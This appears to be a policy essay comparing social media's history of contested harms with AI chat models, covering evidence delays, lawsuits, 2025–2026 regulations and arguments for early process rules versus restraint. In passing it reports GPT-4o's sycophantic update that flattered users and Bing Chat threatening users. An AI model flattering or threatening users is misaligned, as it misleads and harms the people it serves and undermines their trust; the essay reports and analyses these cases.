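Some entries are judgement calls. The only internal evidence on GPT-4o was the testers' feeling that something was off. The July 2025 presidential order on "woke AI" applies only to models the US government buys.

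For Facebook and polarization, the delay could be counted from 2009, when the ranked feed began, from 2011, when Pariser's book came out, or from 2018, when the formula changed. The count could end in 2018, when economists ran a deactivation study, in 2021, when the documents leaked, or in 2023, when the first papers from Meta's election experiments appeared. The nine combinations give delays from under a year to 14 years, with a median of nine, so "roughly a decade" is a fair midpoint for this claim. It fits the claim about teenagers poorly, because researchers could contest that claim in journals within about two years of Twenge's book, although a verdict came ten years after Instagram's announcement.

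It is too early to conclude that evidence of harm will emerge faster for AI, because a ten-year delay cannot show up in products that are four years old. It is fairer to compare products at the same age. Four years after Facebook began ranking its feed, critics had Pariser's anecdotes and no experiment on polarization. Four years after Instagram began ranking its feed, they had disputed surveys and a study of adults, and Meta's slides on body image were still secret. Within four years of its release, ChatGPT had been the subject of randomised experiments, published company figures and lawsuits by nine states. The difference is probably partly because social media came first. Garcia's lawyers, for example, included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was already suing the platforms.

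### Five predictions

The social media cases suggest that AI developers will quickly fix faults that users can see. YouTube announced changes to its recommendations ten months after Tufekci's article, and OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update after four days. Two other AI cases fit this pattern. In February 2023 users found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, sometimes became aggressive and threatened them, and Microsoft patched it. In early 2024 Google apologised after its Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) likens this episode to the earlier accusations of political bias against Facebook and Twitter.

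A company can fix a fault quickly without explaining it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. OpenAI published two accounts of its own failure, but no rule required it to. A quick fix also depends on users disliking the fault, and many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back.

Slow effects, by contrast, should stay in dispute even after good experiments. This seems the safest of the five predictions. In the persuasion experiments, one conversation still had an effect of 1.9 points ten months later. If ratings have an SD of 30 points, that is about 0.06 SD, and detecting it takes about 3,900 people per group. If a year of asking chat models for recipes and help with essays moves people a fifth as far, detecting that would take about 98,000 people per group, or about 35,000 if researchers adjust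 for opinions at the start and opinions at the start and end correlate at 0.8. All of them would have to answer again at the end of the year, and as chat models spread it will become harder to find a control group that does not use them.

The social media cases also suggest that AI developers will hold the decisive data. This was only half true for sycophancy, since outsiders could demonstrate it but not explain it. The prediction has held so far for dependence and self-harm.

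An AI developer might also learn the wrong lesson from Meta, whose own research became some of the best evidence against it, and avoid studying harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that companies should be wary of engineers describing possible design faults in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later show the emails to a jury. A cautious lawyer could advise a developer never to measure whether its model makes lonely people lonelier. According to a University of Cambridge summary of work by Amy Orben and the computational social scientist J. Nathan Matias, some technology executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without causal evidence of harm, and have also declined to fund the studies that would provide it.

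The social media cases suggest that AI developers will probably face liability over deception, product design and the treatment of children before anyone proves harm to a population. The American cases against chatbot companies fit this pattern closely. Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's parents sued over the design of chatbots that their teenage sons had used, and the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege false claims about safety and misuse of children's data. None of these plaintiffs has to show that chatbots harm the average user. The pattern also implies that some harms may never reach a court. An adult whose view of immigration shifts by two points has no injury to sue over, which helps explain why the only government action in the column on opinions is an order about government purchasing.

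Finally, the social media cases predict that remedies will leave the company's central objective in place. Zuckerberg was willing to extend a fix for divisive posts only if it did not reduce engagement much, and Meta's settlement keeps the personalised feed as the default. The AI cases are more mixed. As predicted, Character.AI closed open-ended conversations to under-18s but kept them for adults. OpenAI went further when it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, which changed what the model learns to do and not only who may use it. But OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back when users complained.

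AI developers' incentives may get worse. Appel observed in 2024 that most social media companies relied on advertising, while leading AI companies leaned towards free services with paid subscriptions. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Subscriptions don't fully protect against bad incentives, because customers may be more likely to renew if a model flatters them.

### Differences that help outsiders and differences that hinder them

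Anyone can test a chat model's answers, as users did with GPT-4o, but nobody outside Facebook could test its 2018 formula. Critics can also judge AI companies by standards the companies have already accepted in published texts, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Facebook's critics had no comparable text, so they had to argue that a formula that rewarded quarrels was wrong before they could argue that Facebook had broken a promise.

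Appel notes that social media connects users to one another and a chatbot usually doesn't. Experiments on individuals should therefore miss less of the effect of a chat model than of a feed, which should make their results easier to interpret. A volunteer who switches to a less flattering model escapes most of the flattery, while a volunteer who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by friends and politicians who write for the ranked one. Experiments could still miss part of the effect of a bias that most models share, such as the leftward lean that the audits found, because it could also reach people through colleagues who use the models and through news articles and textbooks written with them.

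Other differences favour the companies. Conversations with a chat model are private, so nobody else sees bad advice unless the user posts it. Appel adds that much of the control over a chat model's content is invisible. Facebook users usually find out when the company removes their posts, but when a developer trains a model to avoid a subject or an argument, the user just gets a different answer.

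The lack of authors may matter even more than she suggests. Many early complaints about Facebook's ranking came from people and groups who had lost reach, such as Peretti at BuzzFeed, the Polish parties and American conservatives. They watched their own numbers every day and had a strong motive to investigate. A charity or political party that a chat model rarely mentions has no such figures and may never find out.

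Models also change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. The X experiment was published about two and a half years after it ran. At that pace, a similar study of GPT-4o started at its release in May 2024 would have come out in late 2026. By then ChatGPT's default had moved to GPT-5, then to GPT-5.5 Instant, then to the GPT-5.6 models. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which they can download and keep, but most people use closed models.

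Appel, who discloses two past research projects with Meta, concludes that the differences between social media and AI are mostly of degree and that regulators can still learn from social media. That seems right for transparency and disputes about bias. It is less convincing for measuring effects, because outsiders can learn more about a chat model's answers than about a feed, but less about what people do with those answers.

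### Do the new rules reach expressed values?

Governments adopted several measures in 2025 and 2026 to make AI developers more accountable. Most address disasters, and few cover the priorities and attitudes that a model shows in ordinary answers.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Reach over expressed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, control of systemic risks | Indirect |
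| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Published plans against catastrophic risk, with audits in Illinois | Almost none |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Assessment by independent organisations | Depends on the assessment |
| US federal memo M-26-04 | Companies that sell models to federal agencies | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Direct |
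| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Slight |

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, what they designed a model to optimise for. A regulator could use this to ask how much weight a company gives to users' approval, but the public has no right to see the documents. The code of practice for the most powerful models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It focuses on strategic attempts to distort beliefs, though, so everyday flattery may not qualify. For ChatGPT, the Digital Services Act may be more useful, because it covers risks to civic debate and mental well-being and requires yearly audits.

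The American state laws are narrower. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier AI, and its law closely follows those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a model that slightly worsens the judgement of a hundred million people.

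Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of whether developers with more than $500 million in revenue follow their own published safety plans. The audits start in 2028, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law because the state does not decide "which models or outputs are good or bad".

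A legislature could extend this method to values by having auditors also check models against the developer's published specification. The legislature would not have to choose the values itself. Under such a rule, auditors could have reported the GPT-4o update as a breach, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. But the rule would also give developers a reason to write vaguer specifications, or none.

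California took a step in this direction in September 2026 with a voluntary scheme. Under SB 813, the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI models, starting on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors. An assessor might well test for sycophancy, but a company that expects to fail can decline to be assessed.

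The federal rule is the only one that explicitly addresses expressed values. The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and neutral. Vought's (2025) memo implementing the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

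The rule is milder in practice than its title. It bans no particular model, as Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes, although the government buys so much that its terms may affect products for everyone. Lawfare objects that sellers can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are exempt. The second objection is somewhat overstated, because agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo also sets no test for neutrality, and researchers have found that a model's measured slant depends heavily on the test. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it, and it does not cover the public's use of ChatGPT.

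This rule also illustrates the danger that a government able to cancel contracts over a model's values can push those values towards its own. The order's title suggests which political side it was meant to counter, but the same objection would apply to a left-wing government. Disclosure rules carry less of this risk than neutrality rules.

Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise processes to ensure their technology "behaves as intended". That phrase could cover a model that starts flattering users by accident, but not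 a slant or habit that the company intended.

The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Meta's settlement over teenagers is stricter because both Meta and the states must approve the auditor.

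### Acting before proof

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier argue for early limits on AI. They trace the harm of social media to advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly, and expect AI to share all five. They worry especially about advertising inside conversations, because users will struggle to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product on its merits or for a fee. They call the decision to leave social media unregulated the biggest mistake, and propose limits on some uses, disclosure rules, stronger antitrust enforcement, data portability and publicly run AI models. They return to the comparison in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025).

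Some items on Sanders and Schneier's list apply to AI better than others. Surveillance and lock-in are real concerns for an assistant that remembers years of private conversations, and advertisements have started to appear in assistants. Virality barely applies to a private chat, although models can fill social media with posts. The larger weakness is that Sanders and Schneier treat the harms of social media as established, when the polarization experiments and the dispute between Haidt and Odgers show how much remains open. Several of their proposals, such as data portability, would be useful even without those harms.

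Casper and colleagues make a more careful case, based on tobacco and fossil fuels instead of social media. They distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as a duty to print nutrition facts. Limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Two of the rules bear directly on the values a model expresses, since they would require developers to document how they intend the model to behave and to report on its effects after release.

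The Facebook documents support this argument. The memo on whether Facebook rewarded outrage stayed inside the company for two years and ten months. A duty to report such findings to a regulator could have removed much of that delay. It would also have helped Facebook's defenders, because outsiders would have seen both the complaints and the employee's argument that ranking was probably good.

Process rules may have greater downsides than Casper and colleagues allow when they call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible". A developer can file hundreds of pages that nobody reads, and Facebook's faulty dataset for Social Science One shows that a company can hand over misleading data without noticing. Casper and colleagues partly address this by asking for public access to redacted documents and for courts to compare one developer's records with another's. But a regulator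 still needs staff who can check the filings, and a law that requires documents without funding people to read them would mostly provide reassurance.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) also proposes acting before harm is proven. Panels of experts or affected people would set the "minimum viable evidence" needed to begin testing a remedy, and would lower that threshold for a company that obstructs research or hides its own tests. This would remove the advantage a cautious lawyer might otherwise see in the company not knowing about harm. Lowering the threshold could also lead to action against a company that is secretive but harmless, so the approach suits trials of a remedy better than permanent bans.

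### The case for restraint

In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Washington think tank ITIF calls the comparison between social media and AI a "false equivalency". ITIF argues that the usual lesson from social media assumes early regulation would have produced a better internet, but people still disagree about what that would be. Some want platforms to remove more posts and others want fewer removed. Even where people share a goal, as with data privacy, Congress has failed for years to agree on a law. Laws can also do unintended harm, and ITIF cites rules against online sex trafficking that can put sex workers in danger.

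The polarization research contains a better example for ITIF's argument than any ITIF uses. Pariser's warning came early but described the wrong problem. If a regulator in 2012 had acted on it and ordered Facebook to show people more posts from the other political side, the rule would have been popular and expensive but probably useless, since showing people fewer like-minded posts barely changed their attitudes in Nyhan's later experiment.

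ITIF's argument is weaker against rules that only require disclosure, because people who disagree about which posts Facebook should remove could still agree that outsiders should see its test results. But Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act either, so even agreement on disclosure is hard to reach.

Earlier panics about technology are also a reason for caution. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, recounts how in 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston described more than half of the children she had studied as severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Comic books, television and video games caused similar alarm. Orben describes a cycle in which the public panics, politicians hand the problem to scientists, and the scientists start again without a theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they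 finish, a new technology arrives and the worry moves on to it. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that researchers should correct the persistent flaws of social media studies so that they don't repeat them when studying AI and children.

These past panics are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Orben says that research never resolved the earlier worries and that people stopped asking. Radio drama may have been harmless, but nobody established that the way doctors established the harm of cigarettes.

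Orben also agrees with ITIF only in part. She rejects the precautionary principle, which requires a company to show that its product is safe, because she considers it extreme and likely to block useful technology. But she also takes up David Collingridge's 1980 argument that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know its effects, and that by the time they do, it is too embedded to change easily. She concludes that technology policy may always be something of a gamble. Her proposal with Matias five years later can be read as a way to act earlier, with less at stake in each decision.

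### One case, badly chosen

Both camps may be reading too much into social media. People cite it as a warning because they think it went badly, and a case chosen for its bad outcome doesn't show how often such outcomes occur. Whether new media technologies do serious harm one time in ten or nine times in ten, someone looking for a warning will find a harmful example to cite. Advocates of restraint have the same problem when they cite only radio and comic books.

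The cases of polarization, teenagers and YouTube provide less evidence than three independent cases would, because they involve a few companies, mostly under American law, in the same decade. If the correlation between them were 0.8, they would carry about as much information as 1.15 independent cases, by the formula used for clustered samples such as pupils from the same year group.

The social media cases are a weak basis for forecasting how much harm chat models will do. Facebook's history, for example, can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's effect on loneliness. The cases are a better basis for predicting how companies and courts will behave, because the causes of that behavior also apply to AI. Google and Meta both run feeds and build chat models, and the same American laws on deception and product design apply to feeds and chat models. A company's lawyers also have the same reasons to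 keep research private whether it concerns a feed or a chatbot.

Chat models will soon provide their own cases. A San Francisco jury may have to decide whether ChatGPT's design contributed to Adam Raine's death, and the eight states will try to prove that OpenAI misled the public. If either case brings OpenAI's internal tests into court, those tests will be better evidence about AI developers than anything Facebook did in 2018.
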